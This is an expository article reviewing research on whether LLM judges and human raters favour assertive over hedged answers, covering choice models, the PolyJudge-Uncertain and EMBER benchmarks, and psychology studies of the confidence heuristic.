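# Do people share the preference of AI judges for assertive phrasing?

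## What would count as a bias toward assertive phrasing?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The usual way to find out whether one LLM answers better than another is to have their answers judged. At first, people nearly always did the judging. Because people read slowly and have to be paid, researchers and companies now give much of this work to another LLM, called an LLM judge, which receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict. LLM judges are useful only if their verdicts roughly match those of careful people, and researchers have found a number of cases where they don't.

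Take the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" and two correct replies, "It is Nouakchott" and "I think it is Nouakchott". These form a minimal pair, meaning two answers with the same content that differ only in the feature under test, in this case the words "I think". In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) gave an LLM judge equally correct pairs of this sort, and it chose the assertive version in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Establishing whether people share this preference is harder than it looks, because "prefers the assertive answer" can describe several habits, some of them sensible.

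### Who judges, and what the verdicts are for

Human raters do the same job as LLM judges. Many are crowdworkers paid to score answers or choose between them, while others are volunteers. For example, in *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited visitors at a conference and online to write a question, read two anonymous models' answers side by side, and vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad".

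A vote like this is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two answers together and picks one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a pointwise rating, the rater judges each answer alone and gives it a score or verdict, such as 6 out of 7 or "correct". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds listwise judging, where the judge ranks a whole set, but only the first two formats matter here. The format makes a difference when two answers are equally good. In a pointwise rating both can score a 6, but a pairwise judge has to pick one unless the rules allow a tie and the judge chooses it.

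Developers use the verdicts to rank models, by combining thousands of wins and losses into a leaderboard, and to train them. For training, they often fit a reward model, which learns from human choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust a chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLM judges now stand in for people in both evaluation and training.

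Raters' tastes therefore affect the models trained on their votes. In the first stage of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. In the second stage, each of ten AI agents received the votes on a model it had trained and had three more days to improve it. The agent whose model gained most also lengthened that model's typical answer from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If raters also mark down hedges, training will push models to leave them out, whether or not the answers are right.

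### Plain statements, strengtheners and hedges

"It is Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with no marker of certainty or doubt. A strengthener adds certainty, as in "I am certain that it is Nouakchott". A hedge, which some papers call a weakener, expresses doubt, as in "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". Assertive phrasing means wording without hedges, so it covers both plain and strengthened statements, which causes confusion.

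If a judge prefers "I am certain that it is Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, but it may be Nouakchott", it may be rewarding certainty, penalizing doubt, or both. Telling these apart requires a neutral version, such as "It is Nouakchott". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared all three kinds of answer and found that most of its LLM judges ranked plain answers highest, answers expressing certainty second, and answers expressing doubt lowest.

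*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), also the source of the Mauritania example, tested different openings on a reward model trained on human choices. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Adding a phrase of certainty to a bare statement therefore lowered the average score by 3.21 points. Anyone who had compared only strengthened and hedged openings would have seen a 2.68-point lead for confidence and might well have reported a preference for certainty.

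People behaved a little differently in the same study. In a trivia game about capital cities, 25 participants saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. They relied on both plain and strengthened openings nearly 90% of the time, and looked the matter up about 90% of the time when the opening was a hedge. A plain statement already sounded confident to these people, and adding a strengthener didn't make them rely on it more. Reliance isn't quite the same as preference, however, because someone can decide to check a hedged answer and still think it's the better one.

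Confident prose may hide a mistake, so a rater can also choose the assertive answer for a reason that has little to do with taste. Someone who accepts "The capital is certainly Nouadhibou" (Nouadhibou is another Mauritanian city) has missed an error rather than weighed certainty against correctness. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perception, meaning which answer a judge takes to be more accurate or more cautious, from prioritization, meaning how much each such quality counts in the final choice. Among the 19 LLM judges in its main comparison, even judges that picked different winners agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. On factual accuracy they agreed on only 64.2%, so perception is less consistent on the quality that matters most for this question.

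### A choice model with a style term

Measuring how much wording matters requires a way to turn choices into quantities. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that each item in a comparison, such as a weight, a shade of grey or a handwriting sample, produces an impression that fluctuates between occasions, and that the observer picks the item with the stronger impression at that moment. The observer nearly always picks the higher one when two items are far apart on the underlying scale, but the fluctuations decide many of the comparisons when they are close. The distance between two items can therefore be calculated from how often each is picked, in units of the fluctuation.

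In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model closely related to Thurstone's. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes the model, in which each item has a positive "worth" and the probability that a rater picks item A over item B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If we define quality as the logarithm of worth, this probability follows a logistic curve in the difference between A's quality and B's. Thurstone's simplest case uses a normal curve instead, and the two models give very similar results in applications.

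Neither version has room for wording. Bradley noticed in his work on food and consumer tests that when the model fits badly, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and this characteristic may sway the choice whenever the item turns up. A hedge could easily play that part. The remedy is to give it a term of its own:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\text{quality gap} + b \times \text{style gap})\right)}$$

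The quality gap is A's quality minus B's. The style gap is 1 if A is assertive and B hedged, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if their wording is equally assertive. The number *b* sets the strength of the preference, and exp(*b*) is the style effect: the factor by which assertive wording multiplies an answer's odds of winning when quality is equal. (A study with all three kinds of wording needs separate terms for strengtheners and hedges, each measured against the plain statement.)

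With *b* = 0.4 the factor is about 1.5, and the formula gives these chances of a win for the assertive answer:

| Quality of the assertive answer | Wins if wording has no effect | Wins with *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units better | 88% | 92% |
| 1 unit better | 73% | 80% |
| equal | 50% | 60% |
| 1 unit worse | 27% | 35% |
| 2 units worse | 12% | 17% |

A style effect can decide between equally good answers and still rarely overturn a clear difference in quality. When the answers are equally good, the assertive one is chosen 60% of the time. When the assertive answer is worse by 2 units, its phrasing raises its share of choices only from 12% to 17%. An effect of this size changes which answer wins the majority only if the hedged answer is better by less than 0.4 units, meaning it would have won less than 60% of the time if phrasing had no effect.

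A judge that strongly prefers assertive answers in ties may also choose them when they are worse. Picking the assertive answer in 99% of ties requires a *b* of about 4.6, and the formula predicts that a judge with that *b* will choose an assertive answer that is 2 units worse 93% of the time. Such a judge is harmless only if real differences in correctness are much larger than 2 units for it, or if it works differently, checking correctness first and using wording only to break ties. Because the scale is in units of the judge's random fluctuation, a large *b* can come from a strong preference or from a mild preference in a very consistent judge. A program that returns the same verdict every time can pick the assertive answer in 100% of ties even if its preference is trivial.

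The value 0.4 is illustrative but plausible. Huang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.394 for answer length from the votes in their second stage, with a 95% interval from 0.242 to 0.559, where the unit is one standard deviation of the relative difference in length. They took the method from Chatbot Arena, a public website for blind votes between models, where Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had added terms for length, headings, bold type and lists, as described in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the resulting scores as showing what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. The adjustment can matter at the top of a ranking. In the first stage of RSI Arena, it cut the lead of NVIDIA's own version of the base model over the best agent-trained version from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to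 one (1,095 to 1,094).

None of those terms measures hedging, and adding one wouldn't settle whether raters are biased against it. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational because longer answers may also be better, and the regression could then attribute an effect of quality to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), on votes from a French arena, likewise warns against reading the adjusted scores as pure skill. The problem could be worse for hedges. If hedged answers are wrong more often, the estimated effect of hedging will include some of the raters' justified dislike of wrong answers. Ordinary pairs also differ in other ways. When Cao and colleagues had people compare two explanations of why a second batch of pancakes browns faster, the raters voted 5 to 2 for a longer one full of "may" and "can" over an unhedged single sentence, presumably because the longer one explained more.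 Minimal pairs avoid these problems because the two answers don't differ in quality.

### When confidence is evidence

A source that sounds sure may well be right more often than one that sounds unsure, so in many cases the style term is not a contaminant to subtract.

Suppose a source is right in 80% of its assertive answers and 50% of its hedged ones. It independently gives one answer of each sort to a question, the two contradict each other, and exactly one is right. The probability that the assertive answer is right and the hedged one wrong is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the odds favour the assertive answer by 4 to 1. A rater who knows nothing else about the subject should choose it every time, and will be right in 80% of such cases. Even a rater who chose it only four times in five, to match the odds, would show a *b* of about 1.4 without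 any bias, far above the 0.4 in the table.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe expressed confidence as a commitment: a speaker who sounds certain is believed more easily but loses more reputation if the claim turns out to be false. Speakers therefore have a reason to sound certain only when they have good grounds. Listeners presume that speakers are calibrated, meaning that how confident they sound matches how often they are right. Psychologists call the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy the confidence heuristic, and experiments with human advisers have tested how far people follow it.

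An anonymous model in a blind vote has no reputation at stake in the same sense, but its wording still carries some information. Zhou and colleagues gave four-option exam questions to nine models, all from 2023 or earlier. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, which by the same arithmetic gives odds of about 2.4 to 1. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at hedges that models produced without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, which gives odds of about 2.6 to 1.

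These odds are probably too generous for two answers to the same question. Hard questions draw more hedges and more errors, so part of the gap in accuracy comes from the difficulty of the question, which is the same for both answers. Hedges would also help most in wrong answers, but 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had none. Given one wrong answer and one right answer at random, judging by their wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

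The argument from evidence also has limits. If a source sounds equally sure whatever the facts, its assertive and hedged answers are right equally often and the odds fall to 1 to 1. Wording adds no evidence if the judge has a reference answer, a known correct answer to check against, or already knows that both answers are right. The argument fails for a minimal pair even if the judge has no outside knowledge. Both replies about Mauritania name Nouakchott, so they are either both right or both wrong, however confident they sound.

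Picking the plain reply is still somewhat understandable. Outside the laboratory, people tend to hedge when they are in doubt, so it is reasonable to trust a hedged reply less. That habit doesn't help with a minimal pair, because researchers add the hedge themselves, whether or not anybody was in doubt. If the question was about correctness, the choice is still an error, but it is different from a preference for assertive phrasing itself, and it should fade once the rater has the correct answer.

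### More correct, or more useful?

Thurstone held that any comparison must first specify what the judge is to compare. Tripathi and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition of bias. An LLM judge shows "distracted evaluation" when a change to an answer alters the verdict but leaves the answer just as good on the stated criterion, and assertiveness is one of the changes they test. A judge asked which of two equally correct answers is more correct should therefore return a tie. If ties aren't allowed, it has to pick one, so only a consistent preference for assertive answers over many pairs is evidence of bias. Datta and Baitalik's judge was given the reference answer, told to pick the more correct reply, and allowed to return a tie, so its preference for assertive phrasing is hard to justify by this standard.

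The plain reply is arguably more useful than the hedged one. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania wants a name. If the name is right, "I think" only adds a reason to go and check, as most of the players in the trivia game did. One could also argue that the hedged reply doesn't fully answer the question. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite the view that a speaker who says "I suppose that" makes no assertion and takes no responsibility for the truth of the message. That seems a fair complaint about helpfulness, but the hedged reply is still correct that the capital is Nouakchott.

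The benefit of a hedge shows up over many answers, but a rater sees only one pair. In later rounds of the trivia game, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Under that scoring, at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues measured in real models, relying on a hedged answer loses 0.36 points on average, while relying on a strengthened one gains 0.06. A user of those models would therefore score better by looking up every hedged answer, even though some are correct. The user can't tell in advance which ones those are, but a rater who already knows the answer doesn't need the warning and sees only the hedge's drawbacks.

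Reasonable people also differ over how much caution they want. Cao and colleagues observe that outside evidence may settle a factual claim, but whether an answer is "appropriately cautious" can depend on the standard used to judge it. In one of their cases, a user asked for a rhyme to be completed. In one answer, the model explained at length that it did not recognise the rhyme and offered a couplet with caveats before and after. The other answer was just a couplet. All seven human raters found the long answer more qualified and the short one more direct, but they split 2 to 5 on which was better. One case with seven raters is little evidence of how common such disagreement is, but none of them had misread the tone, and it would be odd to call either side mistaken.

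RSI Arena asked visitors only to vote for the better answer. A visitor may choose the assertive reply because they mistakenly believe it is correct, because they are impatient with caveats, or because they reasonably guess that its source knows the subject. The vote alone doesn't show which reason applied.

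## How strongly do LLM judges prefer the assertive answer?

The figure of 1,276 wins in 1,280 comes from PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) that Datta and Baitalik published in July 2026. The figure is for one judge, given one prompt, comparing short factual answers. That judge showed no preference when it saw the same answers one at a time, and it almost never chose a wrong answer because it was worded confidently. Other judges have rejected many correct answers that expressed stronger doubt.

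### One judge and 5,120 short answers

Datta and Baitalik took 320 factual questions, each with a reference answer and a deliberately wrong alternative, and put them into English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). They worded each right and wrong answer twice, once plainly and once with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably", which makes 320 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 5,120 answers. No answer contains a strengthener, so the test can show whether judges dislike hedges but not whether they like strong claims.

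The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. In the pointwise test it decided whether a single answer was correct, and in the pairwise test it compared two answers shown in random order. It saw the reference answer in both tests.

A pilot with 80 answers to five questions had suggested a heavy pointwise penalty for hedging. The judge accepted 95% of the correct plain answers (19 of 20) but only 60% of the correct hedged ones (12 of 20). Datta and Baitalik read through the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous enough for a judge to misread. They rewrote the sentence templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and ran the full set. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers (1,278 of 1,280) and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones (1,279 of 1,280). Seven of its ten errors across the full set came from a question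 whose supposedly wrong answer, Luna, is another name for the Moon.

The repair and the jump from five questions to 320 happened together, so nobody can say how much of the pilot's gap came from bad Hindi and how much from bad luck with a tiny sample. Either way, the pointwise penalty disappeared. The pairwise preference was total in the pilot and nearly total in the full run:

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Ties |
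|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

All four ties between correct answers were in Hindi. Confident wording led the judge to choose a wrong answer in only two of 1,280 attempts (bottom row), which is reassuring for anyone who relies on such a judge.

If we count a tie as half a win for each side, the top row gives a *b* of about 6.5 in the choice model from the previous section. This multiplies the plain answer's odds of winning by more than 600. For the correct answer to win as often as it does in the bottom row despite that disadvantage, correctness must be worth nearly 13 units. Wording therefore has a very large effect compared with this judge's random fluctuation, but only about half the effect of correctness.

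### Ties between wrong answers but not between right ones

The middle row doesn't fit the model. A single style term should have the same effect whatever the quality of the two answers, so two wrong answers should produce as lopsided a result as two right ones. Instead, the judge declared a tie in 89% of the wrong pairs and 0.3% of the right pairs, and *b* for the wrong pairs is about 0.13. For this judge, wording seems to matter only once an answer has passed the check against the reference.

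Datta and Baitalik suggest that judges may prefer a plain answer because it looks more like the expected format. If the reference is "Nouakchott", then "It is Nouakchott" is closer to it than "I think it is Nouakchott", so a judge looking for the closest match would have a reason to pick the plain version. When both answers wrongly name Nouadhibou, they are equally far from the reference, so the judge declares a tie. On this account, GPT-4o-mini may not be responding to confidence in particular and would mark down any surplus words. Comparing "It is Nouakchott" with "As for the capital, it is Nouakchott" would test this, as would removing the reference, but the published experiment includes neither test.

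The judge may also have used "tie" to mean "neither of these is right", which fits two failures better than two successes. The voting form in RSI Arena avoids that ambiguity by offering "both are bad" as a separate choice.

When both answers were wrong, GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in 146 pairs, and in 116 of them it picked the plain answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the judge treats confidence as a merit in a right answer and a fault in a wrong one. Plenty of people would agree with that view, since a wrong "I think it is Nouadhibou" misleads its reader less than a wrong "It is Nouadhibou", but a judge that held it should have favoured the hedged answer in these pairs. The first two explanations look more likely, and the data can't separate them.

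### Five judges and stronger hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, by Dongryeol Lee and colleagues, introduced the EMBER benchmark. Unlike PolyJudge-Uncertain, EMBER uses more than one judge, tests strengtheners as well as hedges, and includes pairs with no reference answer. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

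The pointwise part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong, and about 85% were right. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o add a strengthener or a hedge to every answer, using the 20 most common phrases of each kind in real model output. The judge then saw the question, the reference and one version of the answer, and replied yes or no.

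The main measure is the verdict switch rate, the share of items on which adding the phrase changes the judge's verdict in either direction. When hedges were added to GPT-4's right answers, for example, Llama-3-8B switched 47.4% of its verdicts. Nearly all of those switches went against the hedge, with 47.3 points changing from acceptance to rejection and 0.1 points the other way. A high switch rate doesn't always mean bias, though. When both answers in a pair were hedged, the same judge switched 22.1% of its verdicts, but 10.1 points went from right to wrong and 12.0 from wrong to right, which looks more like instability.

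This table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that a weak and a strong judge accepted as correct:

| Judge and type of answer | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, right answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, wrong answers | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o, right answers | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o, wrong answers | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hedges reduced acceptance of the Bing chatbot's correct answers by less, from 92.4% to 66.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 88.9% to 82.3% for GPT-4o. Both judges also caught more wrong answers when hedges were added, because they rejected more answers overall, whether right or wrong.

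Oddly, GPT-4o rejected a quarter of GPT-4's hedged right answers, while its smaller version accepted almost every hedged answer in PolyJudge-Uncertain. The choice of hedges probably explains much of this difference. Datta and Baitalik used mild hedges like "I think". Lee and colleagues sampled from a list on which "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together make up 21% of the hedges. One of their items opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names a television character without further hedging. A judge is arguably right to treat such a reply as a refusal to answer. The team checked the items by hand and adjusted about 2% of the pointwise ones, but a reply can sound natural even when it states that the writer has no answer.

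### Pairs with one right and one wrong answer

For the pairwise part, Lee and colleagues took 823 instructions and gave each a right and a wrong answer. The judge had no reference and couldn't declare a tie, and it saw every pair in both orders. The figures are the share of pairs in which it chose the right answer:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
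| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Strengthened | Plain | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Plain | Strengthened | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| Hedged | Strengthened | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Strengthened | Hedged | 89.4% | 94.8% |

Both judges show the usual order of preference, with plain answers first, strengthened ones second and hedged ones last. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, Llama-3-8B, the weaker judge, picked the right answer slightly less than half the time. A hedge lowered an answer's odds of being chosen by a factor of four to five with Llama-3-8B and about 1.8 with GPT-4o, the stronger judge. A strengthener lowered them by a factor of about 1.6 with Llama-3-8B and 1.4 with GPT-4o.

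Judges may penalize strengtheners partly because they make sentences clumsy. One of the right answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could prefer the plain version regardless of how certain it sounds. But the reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* also scored plain openings above strengthened ones, so clumsiness is unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

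GPT-4o's factor of 1.8 corresponds to a *b* of 0.6. A judge with that *b* should choose the plain answer in about 65% of ties, far below the 99.7% that GPT-4o-mini produced. The models and tasks differ, but averaging also contributes to the gap. Few of EMBER's 823 pairs are close enough for wording to decide, so even a strong effect on those pairs looks weak when averaged over all of them. Tests that pit a right answer against a wrong one can therefore greatly understate the effect of wording when two answers are equally good.

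Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with either kind of phrase, but this seems to come from a slip in their main table. In that table, hedging GPT-4's answers raised the judge's accuracy on right answers from 86.5% to 88.5% and lowered it on wrong answers from 91.7% to 88.5%. Their appendix reports the same results separately for the two sources of questions. When combined, those results show accuracy falling from 91.7% to 88.5% on right answers and rising from 86.5% to 88.5% on wrong ones. The numbers match exactly if the columns for right and wrong answers were swapped. In the pairwise part, GPT-4-turbo behaved like the others, with accuracy dropping from 92.9% to 86.3% when only the right answer was hedged, so all five judges lean against hedges.

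### How hedges reversed a ranking

To test whether this matters in practice, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. As in an ordinary comparison between models, both answers, one of them or neither could be right. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons without any added phrases, but 22.8% when its answers contained hedges.

That shift cuts GPT-4o's odds by a factor of 4.8. When the same judge compared a right answer with a wrong one, hedging the right answer cut that answer's odds of being chosen by a factor of only 3.0. The difference is consistent with wording having more influence when both answers are acceptable.

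The set-up is extreme because only one model's answers were hedged. A model that hedged only some of the time would lose less. But if hedges fell at random on GPT-4o's answers, a straight-line estimate between the two results suggests that this judge would rank the weaker model first once more than 24% of GPT-4o's answers were hedged.

Warning the judge didn't help much. Lee and colleagues told Llama-3-70B that such phrases might be deceptive, and in a separate run they had it reason step by step before its verdict. When the judge compared pairs of answers, a hedge on the right one originally lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points. The drop was 14.2 points with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. However, reasoning also made the judge more accurate in general, which left fewer verdicts for wording to overturn. Measured in odds, the penalty fell from a factor of 3.0 to about 2.7 with either method.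 When the judge graded single answers, hedges lowered the acceptance rate of GPT-4's right answers by 13.6 points with reasoning, compared with 3.0 without it.

### EMBER's test of people

Lee and colleagues also gave the pointwise task to nine proficient English speakers, recruited through a university's online community, using 100 randomly chosen items. Three people judged the plain versions, three the strengthened versions and three the hedged versions. Each participant saw the question, the reference answer and one candidate answer, and marked the candidate correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of the 300 in each group.

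Lee and colleagues conclude that people, unlike LLM judges, aren't biased against hedges. Their test with nine participants is evidence against a very large penalty when people grade answers one at a time. Across all 2,000 answers, hedges lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 26 points and GPT-4o's by about 10, and the participants showed no effect of that size.

The human test could easily have missed smaller biases. Someone who distrusts hedges will reject more right answers, which lowers accuracy, and also more wrong answers, which raises it. Pooled accuracy combines the two effects, and neither the main text nor the appendix on the human test separates them. About 85% of the items in the full set are right answers, so the effects cancel only in part, but enough that the other three LLM judges lost just 1 to 2.5 points of pooled accuracy. With 300 verdicts per group, chance alone can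 move the difference between two groups by about 5 points either way, and that range doesn't account for differences between the people judging. Each wording had its own three people, so a lenient trio in the hedged group could have hidden a real penalty, or a strict one could have created a false penalty.

So three of the five LLM judges would also have passed the test used on humans. One of them is Llama-3-70B, the judge that reversed its ranking of two models when one of them hedged. Its pooled accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

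The test is even less informative about how people choose between two answers. A participant who finds "It is Nouakchott" a better answer than "I think it is Nouakchott" will still mark both as correct, because both match the reference answer and the form has no place to record a preference. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, GPT-4o-mini passed this kind of test, with a difference of one verdict in 1,280, but then chose the plain answer in 99.7% of the pairs. Only a pairwise test can show whether people would do the same. Datta and Baitalik list a comparison with human raters as future work.

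### Judges released since then

The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on 351 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Another model removed assertive wording from the better answer and added some to the worse one, and the researchers counted how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts flipped. GPT-3.5-turbo flipped 35.3% of them. Three judges from 2025 flipped far fewer: DeepSeek-R1 11.6%, OpenAI's o4-mini 10.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%. Models trained specifically as judges did much worse, and Prometheus-7B flipped 68.4%.

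These rates are rough. Some verdicts would have changed after any rewrite, which inflates the rates. However, Hongli Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, still preferred the better answer. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose content had changed by accident, but it also removes pairs whose wording persuaded Gemini to prefer the worse answer, which would lower the rates. The ordering of the judges is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and it agrees with EMBER's pairwise results, where GPT-4o was much harder to sway than GPT-3.5-turbo.

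In October 2026, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of still newer judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. A model rewrote the wrong answer to each question in emphatic language and the right answer in hedged language. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. In a parallel test, invented academic citations misled the judges far more often than emphatic phrasing did, with Opus choosing the right answer 78.8% of the time and Gemma 51.0%.

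These scores are hard to interpret because Yin and colleagues didn't report how the judges did on the original, unaltered pairs. Some of the errors by Gemma and gpt-oss-120b may have come from a lack of knowledge. A prompt that warned of the bias raised both to about 96%, which suggests that wording caused some of the errors. But the emphatic answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that always rejected it would have scored 100%. The one "hedged" answer that they print as an example contains no hedge. It states flatly that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, while the wrong answer begins "It is an indisputable fact". EMBER's judges preferred plain wording to strengthened wording, so a pair like that favors the right answer.

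Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) come closer to a test between equals in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They had one model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, made the tone of one more assertive, and asked five small open models which was better, with ties allowed. Under an ordinary prompt, the assertive rewrite shifted verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 points. This is far from a near-certain win, but neither summary was deliberately hedged, so the test only compared more and less assertive wording. The judges, which include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, are also not meaningfully newer than EMBER's.

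The prompt made a large difference in this experiment. With the ordinary instructions, the five models hardly ever called a tie between two near-identical summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues made them quote evidence for each criterion before scoring, the models called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, and the assertive rewrite shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points. When the models went through a list of criteria without quoting evidence first, they also called many ties, but they were more susceptible to assertive wording, which shifted the verdicts by 8 to 14 points. The four ties in PolyJudge-Uncertain may therefore reflect both the model and the single prompt that Datta and Baitalik used.

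LLM judges that score answers one at a time also penalize hedging in tasks without a single right answer. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had several LLMs score job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model favored the confident answers. An employer might reasonably want a candidate who sounds sure, so this preference is less clearly an error than rejecting "I think it is Nouakchott" when the question asks for the capital of Mauritania.

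The newer tests suggest that strong recent judges seldom prefer an assertive wrong answer to a correct one when they can tell which is correct. The tests don't show whether the preference for assertive wording between equally correct answers has weakened, because none of them gave a strong recent judge a plain and a hedged version of the same right answer. Better judgement of facts wouldn't necessarily weaken that preference. When GPT-4o-mini had the reference, it judged facts almost perfectly but still chose the plain answer over the hedged one nearly every time.

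## Whom do people choose when one adviser sounds surer than another?

EMBER's nine participants marked answers one at a time, so they never had to choose between a plain answer and a hedged one. Psychologists have asked people to make this kind of choice for years, using financial advisers, court witnesses and sports forecasters instead of chatbots. In most of these experiments, people tend to prefer whoever sounds surer. How strongly they do so depends on whether they can check the adviser's record and on exactly what the less certain adviser says.

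### Two advisers and 24 stocks

The name "confidence heuristic" comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

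Both advisers predicted the right direction equally often. If a stock rises, "65%" and "90%" both count as correct because both are above 50%. But the overconfident adviser's numbers were worse to act on. Suppose each adviser is right about 15 of the 24 stocks, or 62.5%. A client who believes "90%" will pay up to 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the adviser is right, and at that price will lose an average of 27.5 cents per bet. A client who believes "65%" will pay up to 65 cents and lose an average of at most 2.5 cents per bet.

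In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, students took the more confident adviser to be more knowledgeable. In the third, confidence also raised their estimate of how many correct calls the adviser had made. Both beliefs were associated with a preference for that adviser. Many students therefore seem to have thought they were picking the better forecaster, so they probably weren't giving up accuracy for a pleasing manner. In the terms Cao and colleagues use for LLM judges, this looks more like a failure of perception than of prioritization.

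A two-thirds majority means odds of 2 to 1, or a *b* of about 0.7 in the choice model. That is close to GPT-4o's 0.6 in EMBER's pairs and far below GPT-4o-mini's 6.5 with equally correct answers. The comparison is loose because the overconfident adviser was arguably the worse one, so the effect of confidence itself may have been larger than 0.7. The majority could also mean either that every student leans slightly towards confidence or that most lean heavily towards it and the rest lean the other way.

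Both advisers spoke in percentages rather than saying "I think" or "I'm not sure", and the students preferred the more extreme percentages. Courtroom research comes closer to testing ordinary hedging.

### Hedges on the witness stand

In 1978, Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr had students hear or read the same testimony in either a "powerful" or a "powerless" style. In the powerless style, the witness used many hedges, hesitations and intensifiers such as "very", and often sounded as if asking a question. Students found this witness less credible.

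This result fits the idea that hedges reduce a speaker's credibility, but the powerless style combines hedges with other features. Hesitations and a questioning tone may account for much of the lost credibility, and neither normally appears in a chatbot's answer. The style also includes intensifiers, which are closer to strengtheners than to hedges. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite several later experiments in which people favoured speakers who made plain assertions over speakers who added phrases such as "as far as I know". That is closer to the contrast between "It is Nouakchott" and "I think it is Nouakchott".

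### When the confident witness is wrong

Listeners don't trust confidence unconditionally. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a visible error, saying the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

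Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one without the error, but less credible with it. A prosecution witness who had made the error but admitted uncertainty was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who had made none. However, each version had only about a dozen readers, so this last result is weak evidence that the two were equally likely to do so.

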